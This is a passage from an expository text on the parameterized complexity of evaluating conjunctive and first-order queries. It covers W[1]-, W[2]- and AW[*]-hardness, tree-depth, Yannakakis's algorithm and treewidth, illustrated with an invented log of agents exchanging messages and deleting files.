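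Now suppose that the query holds, and let a₁ to aₖ be elements that satisfy it. The query contains the condition Edge(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of variables, so every two of these elements share an edge. They are also all different, because no node has an edge to itself and Edge therefore has no row of the form (a, a). So they form a clique of size k. The proof needs the assumption about self-loops because if Edge contained a row (a, a), assigning a to every variable would satisfy the query for every k.

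Counted the same way as the three-agent query, which has length 14, the query for k agents has length q = (3k² + k)/2 − 1, or 99 for k = 8. This length depends only on k, not on the graph. If conjunctive queries had an FPT algorithm with either the query's length or its number of variables as the parameter, clique would therefore have one too. Conjunctive query evaluation is thus W[1]-hard for both parameters.

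The third condition on reductions allows the new parameter to be much larger than the old one, as long as it does not depend on n. Marx illustrates this with an artificial class of queries, each consisting of a clique part with k variables and a separate chain of 2^k further variables. The chain is easy to evaluate, and trying all values for the clique part takes about n^k steps. But the query has more than 2^k symbols, so k is at most log₂ n, and the whole evaluation takes roughly n^(log n) steps. It would be very surprising if an NP-hard problem had such a fast algorithm, so we probably can't use NP-hardness to show that these queries have no polynomial algorithm. W[1]-hardness does provide evidence that they have none, because adding the chain to a clique query is a parameterized reduction, since k + 2^k depends only on k.

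### Why the problem is no harder than clique

When the parameter is the length of the query, evaluating conjunctive queries is also in W[1], so it is W[1]-complete. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis translate the query and the object into a Boolean formula. For each of the query's m atomic conditions and each row that could satisfy it, the formula has one variable, which means that the condition uses this row. For the query about three agents, this gives 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 variables.

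The clauses forbid one condition from using two rows. They also forbid two conditions that share a query variable from using rows that give that variable different values. For example, Msg(x, y) may not use the row (a12, a305) while Msg(y, z) uses (a7, a12), because y would have to be both agent 305 and agent 7.

We then ask whether all the clauses can be satisfied with exactly m variables set to "true". If so, each of the m conditions uses exactly one row, since none can use two. The rows agree wherever conditions share a variable, so they give an assignment of elements to the query's variables that satisfies the query. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the query determines one row for each condition. The new parameter, m, is smaller than q, as the definition requires.

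When the parameter is the number of variables, the argument also requires the relations to be fixed in advance. Limiting the number of variables then limits the query's length, apart from repeated conditions. For example, eight variables allow at most 64 different conditions on Msg. The problem is then W[1]-complete for this parameter too. If each query may use new relations, eight variables can appear in any number of different conditions, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show only that the problem is W[1]-hard and is contained in a higher class.

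### Eight agents in the invented log

With 1,000 agents, the nested loops for the query about three agents try each group six times, once for each order of its members. A program that tries each group once checks 166,167,000 groups, which takes a fraction of a second at a billion groups a second. For eight agents there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ groups, and the same program takes about 760 years. For ten agents it takes about 8 million years, compared with 30 trillion years for the nested loops.

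Adding a variable multiplies n^k by n, which is 1,000 here. Doubling the number of agents multiplies it by only 8 for three variables and by 256 for eight. If the program tries each group only once, going from groups of eight to groups of nine multiplies the work by only about 110, which is less than doubling the number of agents does. But this saving depends on the symmetry of the clique query, so it isn't available for a query whose variables play different roles.

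These are the running times of brute force, and a real log may be much easier to query. A sparse log has few rows, which limits how many answers a query can have. If Msg has N rows, at most N^(3/2) triples (x, y, z) satisfy the query for three agents, and Marx describes algorithms that list them in time proportional to that bound. The exponent is the sum of weights assigned to the conditions so that each variable receives a total weight of at least 1 from the conditions in which it occurs. For three agents, a weight of ½ on each of the three conditions suffices, which gives 3/2. For k agents, the sum is k/2.

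With N = 100,000, the bound for three agents is about 32 million, while the loops take a billion rounds. For eight agents, the bound is N⁴ = 10²⁰, compared with 10²⁴ rounds. The number of agents is still in the exponent. If nearly every agent writes to every other, N is close to n² and the gain disappears.

Pruning often helps more. A program can build groups one agent at a time and drop any group in which two members have exchanged no messages. In the invented log, about one pair in ten exchanged messages. If chance alone determined which pairs did, we would expect about 167,000 groups of three in which every pair exchanged messages, 42,000 of four, 830 of five, one or two of six, and almost certainly none larger. The program would then handle about 260,000 groups, each with at most 1,000 candidates for the next member, and would find in less than a second that no eight agents satisfy the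 query.

This method is too slow on other logs. Suppose the 1,000 agents form seven teams of about 143, and each agent has exchanged messages with everyone outside its own team and nobody inside it. Any eight agents include two from the same team, so the query for eight agents is false. But any seven agents from different teams have all exchanged messages with one another. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ such groups, and a program that builds groups agent by agent takes two weeks to go through them at a billion a second.

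A different program could look for the teams first and then answer at once, but it would be slow on graphs without such teams. Programmers can keep adding tricks of this kind, and they may well find enough of them for one company's logs. If FPT differs from W[1], however, no collection of tricks gives an FPT algorithm that works on every graph.

### The best known exponent

The fastest known general method for clique uses matrix multiplication. It represents the graph as a matrix A with a row and a column for each node, where an entry is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 otherwise. The entry of A × A for nodes a and b is the number of their common neighbours. The diagonal entry of A × A × A for node a counts the three-step walks from a back to itself, and is positive exactly when a belongs to a clique of three. Finding such a clique therefore takes no longer than matrix multiplication,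 which can be done in n^ω steps for n nodes and a constant ω. According to Marx, ω was known in 2021 to be less than 2.3729.

Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak extended the method to larger cliques in 1985. The search for a clique of six agents uses a new graph whose nodes are the 50,000 pairs who exchanged messages. An edge joins two pairs if they have no agent in common and all four agents exchanged messages with one another. A clique of three in the new graph corresponds to a clique of six in the old one. In general, if k is divisible by 3, the nodes of the new graph are the cliques of size k/3, of which there are at most n^(k/3), and the search takes about n^(ωk/3) steps. This lowers the exponent from k to about 0.79k.

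Marx knew of no significant improvement in the 35 years after that. For relations with three columns, even this saving disappears. Suppose a log records three-way conversations, and the query asks for k agents such that every three of them had a conversation together. Nobody knows a method for this query that is substantially better than trying every group of k agents.

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, it limits how far the exponent can fall. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of Boolean formulas with v variables and three-part clauses in time 2^o(v). It also implies that no algorithm evaluates conjunctive queries with k variables in time f(k)·n^o(k), whatever the function f, where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k, such as √k. The bound is in terms of the number of variables because the length q of the clique query grows as k², so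 in terms of length the same reduction excludes only exponents that grow more slowly than √q.

### What W[1]-hardness establishes

W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm only if FPT differs from W[1], as is conjectured. The main support for this conjecture is that many people have tried and failed to find an FPT algorithm for clique.

The reduction is useful even to somebody who doubts the conjecture because, as Marx argues, a conditional result of this kind shows where the difficulty lies. If a database engineer wrote a program that evaluated every conjunctive query in 2^q·n³ steps, it would also find cliques of size k in roughly 2^(1.5k²)·n³ steps, since the clique query has a length of about 1.5k². That would settle a question that graph theorists have studied for decades. The difficulty therefore comes from the clique problem, not from indexes, storage formats or other features of databases.

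On its own, W[1]-hardness excludes only running times of the form f(k)·n^c. It still allows an algorithm that takes n^√k steps, or even n^(log log k), which for any realistic query would be as good as a fixed exponent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, excludes these running times too.

W[1]-hardness is also a worst-case result. An FPT algorithm has to meet its time bound on every object, including logs like the one with seven teams, so we can't infer from W[1]-hardness how many real logs are difficult or how long a given program will take on one of them.

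W[1]-hardness is a property of a family of queries with no limit on their size, so it does not apply to the query for eight agents or to any other single query. The eight-agent query fixes k at 8, and an algorithm that answered it in n² steps would not contradict the conjecture, which excludes only a common exponent for all k. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Marx gives a lower bound for individual query shapes, but its exponent contains an unspecified constant, so for eight variables the bound could be lower than the time needed to read the log.

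Some long queries are easy to evaluate. A query for a chain of 200 messages, each sharing an agent with the next, has 201 variables, but it is easy because each condition shares variables only with its neighbours in the chain. In the clique query, by contrast, every variable shares a condition with every other.

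## First-order specifications and the class AW[*]

First-order sentences add "or", "not" and "every element" to the language of conjunctive queries, so checking them is W[1]-hard too. Of these additions, only "every element" takes the problem beyond W[1].

Database theorists call queries built from "and", "or" and "some element" monotone, or positive. Rodney Downey, Michael Fellows and Udayan Taylor showed in 1996 that evaluating monotone queries is still W[1]-complete. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis explain that "or" adds little difficulty because a program can rewrite the query as a list of conjunctive queries and check them one by one. A query with ten conditions of the form "A or B" becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctive queries. The length of the list is exponential in q but does not depend on the object.

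A "not" directly in front of an atomic condition does not raise the class either. To express that two agents exchanged no messages, one could add a relation listing the 900,000 ordered pairs of agents that are missing from Msg. For relations with many columns such a list would be far too long, so Flum and Grohe, in *Model-Checking Problems as a Basis for Parameterized Intractability*, sort the rows of each relation, as in a dictionary. A row is absent exactly when its place in the order lies before the first row, after the last row or between two neighbouring rows. One can express this in the sentence with "some element" and a few extra variables, without "not".

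The situation changes with "every element", or with "not" in front of "some element", which amounts to the same thing.

### Agents who reach everyone

Suppose a company wants to warn all 1,000 agents in the invented log by notifying only k of them. Each of the k passes the warning on to the agents it has exchanged messages with. The company needs k agents such that every other agent exchanged messages with at least one of them, which graph theorists call a dominating set. As a sentence:

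∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y ( ¬Agent(y) ∨ y = x₁ ∨ Msg(y, x₁) ∨ … ∨ y = xₖ ∨ Msg(y, xₖ) )

The condition ¬Agent(y) exempts events and files. The k elements need not be different, because a group that reaches everyone still does so after more agents join it. Unlike a conjunctive query, the sentence can become false when the log grows, for example when it gains a new agent that writes to nobody.

The fast algorithm for vertex cover does not work here because it relies on having only two options at each step. If the group does not reach agent y, then y or one of its contacts has to join. The average agent in the log has 100 contacts, which gives 101 options. Eight such choices give about 10¹⁶ sequences, compared with 256 for vertex cover. In a dense log, the number of options approaches n.

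Flum and Grohe relate this difference to the form of the conditions. A set X is a vertex cover if, for every row Msg(y, z), y or z is in X. It is a dominating set if, for every y, there is some x in X that equals y or is in contact with it. In the second condition, X appears inside a "some", so there is no fixed limit on the number of ways to repair a failure. Flum and Grohe prove that the problem of finding a group of size k is in FPT whenever X appears inside no "some" and no "not". Dominating set also becomes FPT if the number of contacts per agent has a fixed limit.

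Pruning does not help as it did with cliques, because a group that fails to reach some agents may reach them when it gains another member. If chance alone determined who wrote to whom, the smallest dominating set in the log would have about 22 members, and there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ groups of that size.

### Why dominating set is W[2]-complete

The definition of W[2] is like that of W[1], except that the clauses of the Boolean formula may have any length. To show that dominating set is in W[2], we use a Boolean variable X_a for each agent a, where X_a is true if a is in the group. For each agent b, one clause joins X_b and the variables of all b's contacts by "or". For the invented log, this gives 1,000 clauses with an average of 101 variables each. Setting k variables to true satisfies every clause exactly when the corresponding k agents reach everyone.

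Downey and Fellows proved the other direction, that every problem in W[2] has a parameterized reduction to dominating set. A convenient starting point is Flum and Grohe's result that W[2] stays the same if the clauses contain no "not". In their proof, Boolean variables record which element an ordinary variable x stands for. "x is not agent 12" can then be written as "x is agent 1, or agent 2, or …", a long clause that lists all the other agents and contains no negation.

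Given clauses of this kind and a number k, the reduction builds a graph with one node for each Boolean variable and one for each clause. Edges join every two variable nodes and join each clause node to the variables in its clause. If setting k variables to true satisfies every clause, their nodes form a dominating set. Conversely, suppose that k nodes form a dominating set. Any clause node among them can be replaced with a variable from that clause, which is adjacent to the clause node and to all the other variable nodes. The set then contains only variables, including at least one from every clause, so setting them to true satisfies all the clauses. If the replacements leave fewer than k variables, any others can be added. The parameter is k on both sides, so this is a parameterized reduction.

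Every problem in W[1] is also in W[2]. An FPT algorithm for dominating set would therefore give one for clique, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds.

### Short and long blocks of quantifiers

The sentence for dominating set has a block of k "some" quantifiers followed by a single "every". Flum and Grohe study sentences with all their quantifiers at the front, in t blocks that alternate between "some" and "every", starting with "some". If only the first block can grow and each later block has one quantifier, model checking for these sentences is complete for the class W[t]. The problem stays in W[t] if each later block may have up to any fixed number of quantifiers. If all the blocks can grow, model checking is complete for the class A[t].

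| Class | Quantifiers at the front of the sentence |
|---|---|
| W[1] = A[1] | ∃…∃ |
| W[2] | ∃…∃ ∀ |
| A[2] | ∃…∃ ∀…∀ |
| W[3] | ∃…∃ ∀ ∃ |
| A[3] | ∃…∃ ∀…∀ ∃…∃ |

The length of the later blocks determines how hard it is to check a proposed choice for the first block. For dominating set, a program can check a proposed group by going through the agents once. For sentences of the W[t] form, t − 1 quantifiers remain after the first block, so trying all their values takes about n^(t−1) rounds, with the same exponent for every k.

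In A[2], even checking a proposed solution can be hard. Suppose we ask for k agents such that every m agents who all exchanged messages with one another include at least one of the k, with both k and m in the parameter. The sentence has the form ∃x₁…∃xₖ ∀y₁…∀yₘ. To check a proposed group, a program must determine whether the remaining agents contain a clique of size m, which is a W[1]-complete problem.

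The two hierarchies can also be described in terms of Boolean formulas. As in the circuit for a fixed sentence, "every element" becomes a wide "and", and "some element" becomes a wide "or". The problems in W[t] therefore reduce to satisfying a formula with t alternating layers of these by choosing k variables to set to true. For A[t], one layer can be enough, but the variables are chosen in t rounds.

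Every problem in W[t] is also in A[t]. When Flum and Grohe introduced the A-hierarchy, they left open whether the two classes are equal for t ≥ 2.

### A game with a limited number of choices

First-order sentences can have any number of quantifier blocks, so none of these levels is known to contain model checking for all of them, but the class AW[*] does contain it. Its definition uses alternating weighted satisfiability, a problem that Abrahamson, Downey and Fellows introduced and that can be described as a game.

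The game uses a Boolean formula whose variables are divided into groups, and group i has a quota kᵢ. The first player sets exactly k₁ variables of group 1 to true. The opponent then sets exactly k₂ variables of group 2 to true, the first player sets k₃ variables of group 3 to true, and so on. All other variables are false. The first player wins if the formula is true at the end. The problem is to decide whether the first player can win however the opponent plays, and the quotas are the parameter.

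AW[*] contains every problem that has a parameterized reduction to this one. The formula may have any fixed number of layers of "and" and "or", but Flum and Grohe prove that the class stays the same if the formula must consist of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins at most two variables or negated variables by "or".

In the PSPACE-complete game for quantified Boolean formulas, the players set every variable, so the number of choices grows with the formula. Here a group may contain thousands of variables, but the players set only k of them to true in total, where k is the sum of the quotas. With n variables, the game can go at most n^k ways. A program can try them all, so every problem in AW[*] is in XP.

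### From the game to a sentence, and back

Downey, Fellows and Taylor proved in 1996 that first-order model checking, with the length of the sentence as the parameter, is AW[*]-complete. The sketch here follows the later proof by Flum and Grohe, with a simpler encoding of the clauses.

To show that model checking is AW[*]-hard, we turn a game into an object and a sentence. The object has one element for each Boolean variable and, for each group, a relation that lists its members. It also has a relation for each kind of clause. For example, NotBoth(u, v) holds if the formula contains the clause ¬u ∨ ¬v.

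The sentence's quantifiers follow the order of play: "there are k₁ different elements of group 1 such that for all k₂ different elements of group 2 there are …". It ends with the condition that, for all elements u and v, any clause joining them is satisfied. An element u counts as true if it is one of the k chosen elements, written u = x₁ ∨ … ∨ u = xₖ. The sentence is true exactly when the first player can always win. Its length depends only on the quotas, so this is a parameterized reduction.

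To show that model checking belongs to AW[*], we have to turn an object and a sentence into a game. Flum and Grohe first rewrite both so that the quantifiers come first, followed by conditions joined by "and" that each mention at most two variables. Suppose the sentence now has three blocks of quantifiers, ∃x₁…∃xₕ ∀y₁…∀yₖ ∃z₁…∃zₘ. The game has one Boolean variable for each pair of a quantified variable and an element, such as "x₁ is agent 12". Each block becomes a group of Boolean variables whose quota is the number of quantified variables in the block.

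One set of clauses in the formula forbids the first player from giving a variable two values, and another encodes the conditions. For example, if the sentence contains Msg(x₁, z₁) and the object has no row (a12, a305), a clause forbids x₁ from being agent 12 while z₁ is agent 305.

The opponent could still cheat by giving y₁ two values and y₂ none. A clause against this would not help, because breaking it would make the formula false and the opponent would win. Flum and Grohe instead let the first player expose the cheating in the last turn. They increase the last quota from m to m + 1 and add some Boolean variables to the last group:

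- One says that the opponent has played fairly. The first player sets it to true and uses the other m choices to give z₁ to zₘ their values.
- For each yᵢ, another says that yᵢ has no value. A clause forbids setting it to true if yᵢ has one, so the first player can't make a false accusation.
- A further m variables are dummies. After a correct accusation, the first player uses up the quota with them and does not have to give any z a value.

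After an accusation, every clause that mentions a value of some z holds automatically, because no z has a value. The remaining conditions mention only x's and y's. If the sentence is true, the first player has chosen the x's so that these conditions hold for all values of the y's. Cheating therefore doesn't help the opponent, and the first player can win exactly when the sentence is true.

AW[*] contains all levels of both hierarchies, so an FPT algorithm for first-order model checking would give FPT algorithms for clique and dominating set. First-order model checking has no FPT algorithm if FPT differs from AW[*], which might be true even if FPT were equal to W[1]. The evidence against an FPT algorithm is therefore stronger for first-order sentences than for conjunctive queries.

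### Length, quantifier rank and variable names

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis classify first-order queries differently, and their result depends on whether the parameter is the query's length or its number of variables. They start from the problem of deciding whether a circuit of AND and OR gates can be made to output 1 by setting k of its inputs to 1. With no limit on the circuit's depth, this problem is complete for W[P], which contains every W[t].

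In their reduction, the gates of the circuit are the elements of the object, and Wire(x, y) holds if gate y feeds into gate x. They describe the circuit two levels at a time. An OR gate x is true if

∃y ( Wire(x, y) ∧ ∀x ( ¬Wire(y, x) ∨ "x is true" ) )

which means that some AND gate y feeds into x, and all the gates that feed into y are true. The formula then replaces "x is true" with another copy of itself, and continues in this way down to the inputs. The name x appears twice, for two different gates. This is allowed because the formula no longer needs the outer gate once it has moved on to y. The whole query therefore uses only k + 2 names, whatever the depth of the circuit, but its length grows with the depth.

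If the parameter is the number of variables, the reduction shows that first-order queries are W[P]-hard. If the parameter is the length, the reduction works only for circuits of limited depth, so it shows W[t]-hardness for every t. This agrees with the theorem of Downey, Fellows and Taylor that the exact class for length is AW[*]. The choice of parameter matters even more for monotone queries, which are in W[1] when the parameter is the length but W[SAT]-hard when it is the number of variables. Like W[P], W[SAT] is above all the W[t].

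A third possible parameter is the quantifier rank, the greatest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. The approval sentence has rank 3. *On first-order model checking parameterized by the number of variables* (Jedelský, 2026) compares rank with the number of variable names. For a fixed set of relations, the sentences of a given rank express only finitely many different conditions, so a limit on the rank indirectly limits the length. One can also rename the variables of any sentence so that it has no more names than its rank.

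A limit on the number of names does not limit the rank. Three names are enough to say that a chain of 200 messages leads from agent x to agent y:

1. For a chain of one message, write Msg(x, y).
2. For a longer chain, write ∃z ( Msg(x, z) ∧ ∃x ( x = z ∧ … ) ), where the dots stand for the formula for a chain that is one message shorter.

The second step moves x along the chain and frees z for the next agent. The finished formula has about 2,000 symbols. Nested loops would take more than 1,000¹⁹⁹ rounds for the 1,000 agents. A program can instead work from the inside out, storing a table of the values that satisfy each part of the formula. With s names, this takes about q·n^s steps. Here that is 2 × 10¹² steps, or about half an hour at a billion steps a second.

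Length is the natural parameter when a person writes a short specification and checks it against a large log. The number of names becomes relevant when a program generates long specifications that reuse a few names. Being FPT in the number of names is also a stricter requirement than being FPT in length, because the algorithm's running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the sentence.

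### When few names are enough

Jedelský asks for which classes of graphs such an algorithm exists, and answers the question for classes closed under deleting nodes and edges. If FPT differs from AW[*], first-order model checking on such a class is FPT in the number of names exactly when its graphs have bounded tree-depth.

One can arrange the nodes of any graph in one or more rooted trees so that every edge of the graph joins a node to one of its ancestors. The graph's tree-depth is the smallest possible height of such an arrangement, counted in nodes. If 999 agents exchange messages only with a coordinator, the graph of their messages has tree-depth 2, with the coordinator as the root. A path of 1,000 nodes has tree-depth 10, which one achieves by taking the middle node as the root and dividing each half in the same way. Tree-depth grows without limit as paths get longer.

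The algorithm for graphs of bounded tree-depth works through the tree from the bottom up, and where more than s identical branches hang from the same node, it keeps only s. A sentence with s names can refer to at most s elements at a time, so it can't distinguish s identical branches from a larger number. For sentences with three names, a coordinator with three contacts is equivalent to one with 999, however long the sentence is. The size of the reduced tree depends only on s and the tree-depth, so the algorithm can then evaluate the sentence by brute force.

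If the graphs in such a class have unbounded tree-depth, the class contains all paths, and Jedelský proves that the problem is already AW[*]-hard on paths. The reduction takes any graph with n nodes and any sentence about it, and replaces the graph with a path of n nodes, whose i-th node stands for the graph's i-th node. The path doesn't record the graph's edges, so the new sentence has to include them. The reduction replaces each statement that x and y share an edge with a list of all the graph's edges: "x is the first node of the path and y is the fifth, or x is the second and y is the ninth, or …". The list identifies each node by its distance from one end of the path, which takes only four names. The number of names therefore depends only on the rank of the original sentence, although each list may have a length proportional to n³.

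This reduction moves nearly all of the data from the object into the specification, the opposite of what the clique reduction does. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a short specification is hard to check on a path. Checking specifications on paths is easy when the parameter is the specification's length.

Tree-depth is not the right measure for classes that are closed under deleting nodes but not edges, since these may contain very dense graphs with a simple structure. One example is the log with seven teams, in which agents exchanged messages with everyone outside their own team and nobody inside it. Its tree-depth is 858, yet a tree with two levels below the root describes it completely. The first level contains the seven teams, and the second contains the agents, each below their own team. Two agents exchanged messages exactly when they are below different teams.

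Shrub-depth is a measure based on trees of this kind. The graph's nodes are the tree's coloured leaves, and the colours of two leaves and the distance between them determine whether they share an edge. Jedelský proves that model checking is FPT in the number of names on every class of bounded shrub-depth, and conjectures that it is AW[*]-hard on all other classes closed under deleting nodes. The hardness proof covers only some of these other classes. To cover the rest, it needs an efficient way to construct certain graphs that the class must contain, and nobody has found one that always works.

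## Restrictions on the specification that remove the large exponent

A conjunctive query can be easy, like the chain of 200 messages, or hard, like the search for k agents who all exchanged messages, depending on how its conditions share variables. For several patterns of sharing, known algorithms keep the query's length out of the exponent.

### A chain query on a small log

A join tree of a conjunctive query is a tree whose nodes are the query's atomic conditions, arranged so that the conditions containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. A query is acyclic if it has a join tree. One can test this by repeatedly crossing out any variable that occurs in only one condition and any condition whose variables all occur in another condition. The query is acyclic exactly when nothing remains. The query for three agents who all exchanged messages is not acyclic, because each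 variable occurs in two conditions and no condition contains all the variables of another, so nothing can be crossed out.

Suppose somebody asks whether x wrote to y, y wrote to z and z deleted a file. Let Wrote list the sender first, and let Deleted list agents with the files they deleted:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃f ( Wrote(x, y) ∧ Wrote(y, z) ∧ Deleted(z, f) )

The join tree is a path with Wrote(y, z) in the middle, and we root it at Wrote(x, y). Yannakakis's algorithm, from *Algorithms for Acyclic Database Schemes* (1981), gives each condition its own copy of its relation and then makes two passes over the tree. The upward pass goes from the leaves to the root and deletes every row that matches no row in the table below. The downward pass returns to the leaves and deletes every row that matches no row in the table above.

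In a small log, Deleted has the rows (a3, f1), (a5, f2) and (a7, f3), and Wrote has six rows:

| Row of Wrote | In the copy for Wrote(x, y) | In the copy for Wrote(y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| (a1, a2) | Stays | Goes on the way up: a2 deleted nothing |
| (a2, a3) | Stays | Stays |
| (a2, a4) | Goes on the way up: a4 wrote to nobody | Goes on the way up: a4 deleted nothing |
| (a3, a5) | Goes on the way up: a5 wrote only to a1, who deleted nothing | Stays |
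| (a5, a1) | Goes on the way up: a1 wrote only to a2, who deleted nothing | Goes on the way up: a1 deleted nothing |
| (a6, a3) | Stays | Goes on the way down: nobody wrote to a6 |

The downward pass also deletes (a7, f3), because nobody wrote to a7. A yes-or-no query needs only the upward pass, and the answer is yes if the root still has a row afterwards. Comparing neighbouring tables is enough because if two distant conditions share a variable, every condition between them contains it too.

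Neither pass creates a row, so no table grows. A program that built the chains step by step could run out of memory. If each of the 1,000 agents in the large invented log had exactly 100 contacts, there would be 10⁴⁰³ chains of 200 messages. The upward pass for that query compares 199 pairs of tables with 100,000 rows each, so it reads about 40 million rows.

After both passes, every remaining row belongs to at least one answer. A program can then join the tables without building combinations that are not part of any answer. In the small log, it finds three answers: (a1, a2, a3, f1), (a2, a3, a5, f2) and (a6, a3, a5, f2). Database theorists call the deleted rows dangling. In a three-table example from the University of Mons (UMONS 2024), nine of the twelve rows are dangling. Suciu (2026) gives the running time as proportional to the combined size of the input and output, both for yes-or-no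 queries and for queries that return the values of all their variables.

This is optimal, since any program must read the input and print the output. Yet *Database Theory in Action* (Koutris, Vansummeren and colleagues, 2026) reports that few database systems have adopted the algorithm because it performs poorly in practice. The passes take time even when there is little to delete, and the guarantee matters most on inputs where ordinary methods fail.

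### Reusing variable names

By reusing names, as in the three-name formula for a chain of 200 messages, one can write the chain query with only two:

∃x ∃y ( Wrote(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( Wrote(y, x) ∧ ∃y Deleted(x, y) ) )

A program works from the inside out, as in the upward pass. It first lists the agents who deleted a file, then lists the agents who wrote to any of them, and finally checks whether anyone wrote to an agent on the second list.

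In 1995, Vardi studied queries of any length with at most k variable names. Each part of such a query has at most k free variables, so on an object with n elements, a table of its satisfying values has at most n^k rows. "And" keeps the rows that two tables share, "not" replaces a table by its complement, and "some element" drops a column. Evaluating a query of length q therefore takes at most about q·n^k steps. For fixed k, this bound is polynomial in the sizes of both the query and the object, so the restriction lowers the combined complexity of first-order queries from PSPACE-complete to PTIME.

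The number of names remains in the exponent. Finding a clique of size k takes k names, so the bound does not contradict W[1]-hardness.

Phokion Kolaitis and Vardi characterised the conjunctive queries of this kind by their treewidth. Treewidth is defined on a graph whose nodes are the query's variables, with an edge between any two that occur in the same condition. A tree decomposition arranges sets of variables, called bags, in a tree. Every condition must have all its variables in some bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must be connected in the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition. The chain query has treewidth 1, with bags {x, y}, {y, z} and {z, f}. The query for a clique of size k has treewidth k − 1, because some bag must contain all its variables.

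A conjunctive query of treewidth k − 1 can be written with k variable names. The construction starts at the root of the tree decomposition and gives each variable in that bag its own name. At each bag below, new variables take the names of those that have dropped out. This is safe because the bags containing a given variable are connected, so a variable that drops out never returns further down. Conversely, any sentence built from "some" and "and" with k names describes a conjunctive query of treewidth at most k − 1.

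For example, a query for nine agents in a ring, each of whom exchanged messages with the next, has treewidth 2. It can be written with three variable names, because one stays with the first agent while the other two are reused for successive agents round the ring. Evaluating the query this way for 1,000 agents takes around 10¹⁰ steps, or ten seconds at a billion steps a second, compared with 10²⁷ rounds for nested loops.

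### Fixpoint queries with two names

According to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, Vardi found that fixing the number of variables also makes the combined complexity of fixpoint queries polynomial. *The Fixpoint Bounded-Variable Queries are PSPACE-Complete* (Dziembowski, 1996) showed that this can't hold in general unless PTIME equals PSPACE. It constructed a single finite database on which evaluating fixpoint queries with only two variable names is PSPACE-complete.

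The relations that a fixpoint query builds can serve as extra memory. For example, a query on an object with three elements, 0, 1 and c, can encode a quantified Boolean formula that begins with ∃X₁ ∀X₂. The query translates ∃X₁ as "there is some y among 0 and 1" and defines a relation R₁ whose first round adds y. R₁ now stores the value of X₁, so the rest of its definition can reuse the name y for X₂ and store that value in a relation R₂. The innermost part looks up the stored values, and each relation adds c if the part of the formula inside it is true. Every Boolean variable gets its own relation, and two names suffice for all of them.

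Limiting the number of names therefore bounds memory in first-order logic but not in fixpoint logic. Dziembowski also identified a restricted fixpoint logic for which Vardi's bound holds.

### Which conjunctive queries are tractable

Bounded treewidth makes conjunctive queries easy, but other properties might do so too. Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin, in *When is the evaluation of conjunctive queries tractable?*, ruled this out for classes defined by the graph of the query. For any class C of graphs, they consider all conjunctive queries whose graph is in C. If FPT differs from W[1], the following statements are equivalent:

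- Evaluating these queries is FPT in the length of the query.
- Evaluating them takes polynomial time in the combined length of the query and the object.
- The graphs in C have bounded treewidth.

The second statement concerns ordinary polynomial time, but the proof still relies on the parameterized conjecture. Grohe and colleagues prove the last two statements equivalent under the weaker assumption that PTIME differs from NP, but only for classes closed under deleting nodes, deleting edges, and merging adjacent nodes.

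The proof uses a theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, which implies that a class of graphs with unbounded treewidth yields arbitrarily large grids through these same operations. The proof then expresses clique as a grid query. The grid has k rows, one for each member of the clique, and k(k−1)/2 columns, one for each pair of members. Each cell is a variable whose value is an agent together with an edge. Neighbouring cells in a row must have the same agent, and neighbouring cells in a column must have the same edge. In the column for members i and j, the agents in rows i and j must be endpoints of the edge, and the agents in all other rows must not be. When k is at least 3, a grid that meets these conditions gives k different agents with an edge between every two. The number of variables depends only on k, and for a clique of eight it is 8 × 28 = 224.

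The theorem covers all queries on a given graph, including those with extra conditions that tie each variable to its place in the grid. Without such conditions, a large grid query can be trivial. If its only relation is Msg, the variables can alternate between two agents who exchanged messages, like the colours on a chessboard, so the query is equivalent to Msg(x, y). In 2007, Grohe extended the classification to classes of individual queries, where the difficulty depends on the treewidth of each query's smallest equivalent. His theorem assumes that FPT differs from W[1], that a program can list the queries in the class, and that the number of columns in a relation has a fixed limit.

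Treewidth can overstate the difficulty of a query when relations may have any number of columns. A query with the single condition R(x₁, …, x₁₀) has treewidth 9, but a program can evaluate it by checking whether R has a row. Hypertree width instead counts the conditions needed to cover the variables in each bag. Acyclic queries have hypertree width 1, and queries of bounded hypertree width are tractable.

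Some queries need more than one tree decomposition. Suppose agent x wrote to file y, agent z read y and approved the deletion of file w, and x deleted w:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w ( Write(x, y) ∧ Read(z, y) ∧ Approve(z, w) ∧ Delete(x, w) )

Here each relation has N rows, each pairing an agent with a file. The four variables form a ring, which has two useful decompositions, one with bags {x, y, z} and {x, z, w} and the other with bags {y, z, w} and {x, y, w}. For either decomposition, there are objects on which the table for a bag has about N² rows. For example, if half the agents wrote to one file and the other half read it, the table for {x, y, z} contains every pair of a writer and a reader.

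Splitting the data avoids this. We call y popular if more than √N agents read it, and w popular if more than √N agents deleted it.

1. If neither file is popular, use the first decomposition. Each row of Write extends to at most √N readers, and each row of Approve to at most √N deleters, so both tables have at most N^(3/2) rows.
2. If one of the files is popular, use the second decomposition. There are fewer than √N popular files of each kind, and combining each with the N rows of a relation again gives at most N^(3/2) rows.

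For a million rows, this is 10⁹ instead of 10¹². Submodular width is the exponent that such plans achieve when they may split the data and use a different decomposition for each part, and here it is 3/2. *Query Optimization and Evaluation via Information Theory* (Abo Khamis, Ngo and Suciu, 2026) reports that Marx proved that bounded submodular width characterises the tractable classes when relations may have any number of columns. His theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis and covers all queries with a given pattern of shared variables, so each condition may use its own relation. "Tractable" here means FPT, so the exponent of N is bounded, but the running time may still grow very fast with the length of the query.

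### Adding "not equal"

A single inequality can destroy acyclicity. Suppose an auditor looks for a deletion that one agent approved and a different agent carried out:

∃a ∃d ∃f ∃x ∃y ( By(a, x) ∧ Approve(a, f) ∧ Delete(d, f) ∧ By(d, y) ∧ x ≠ y )

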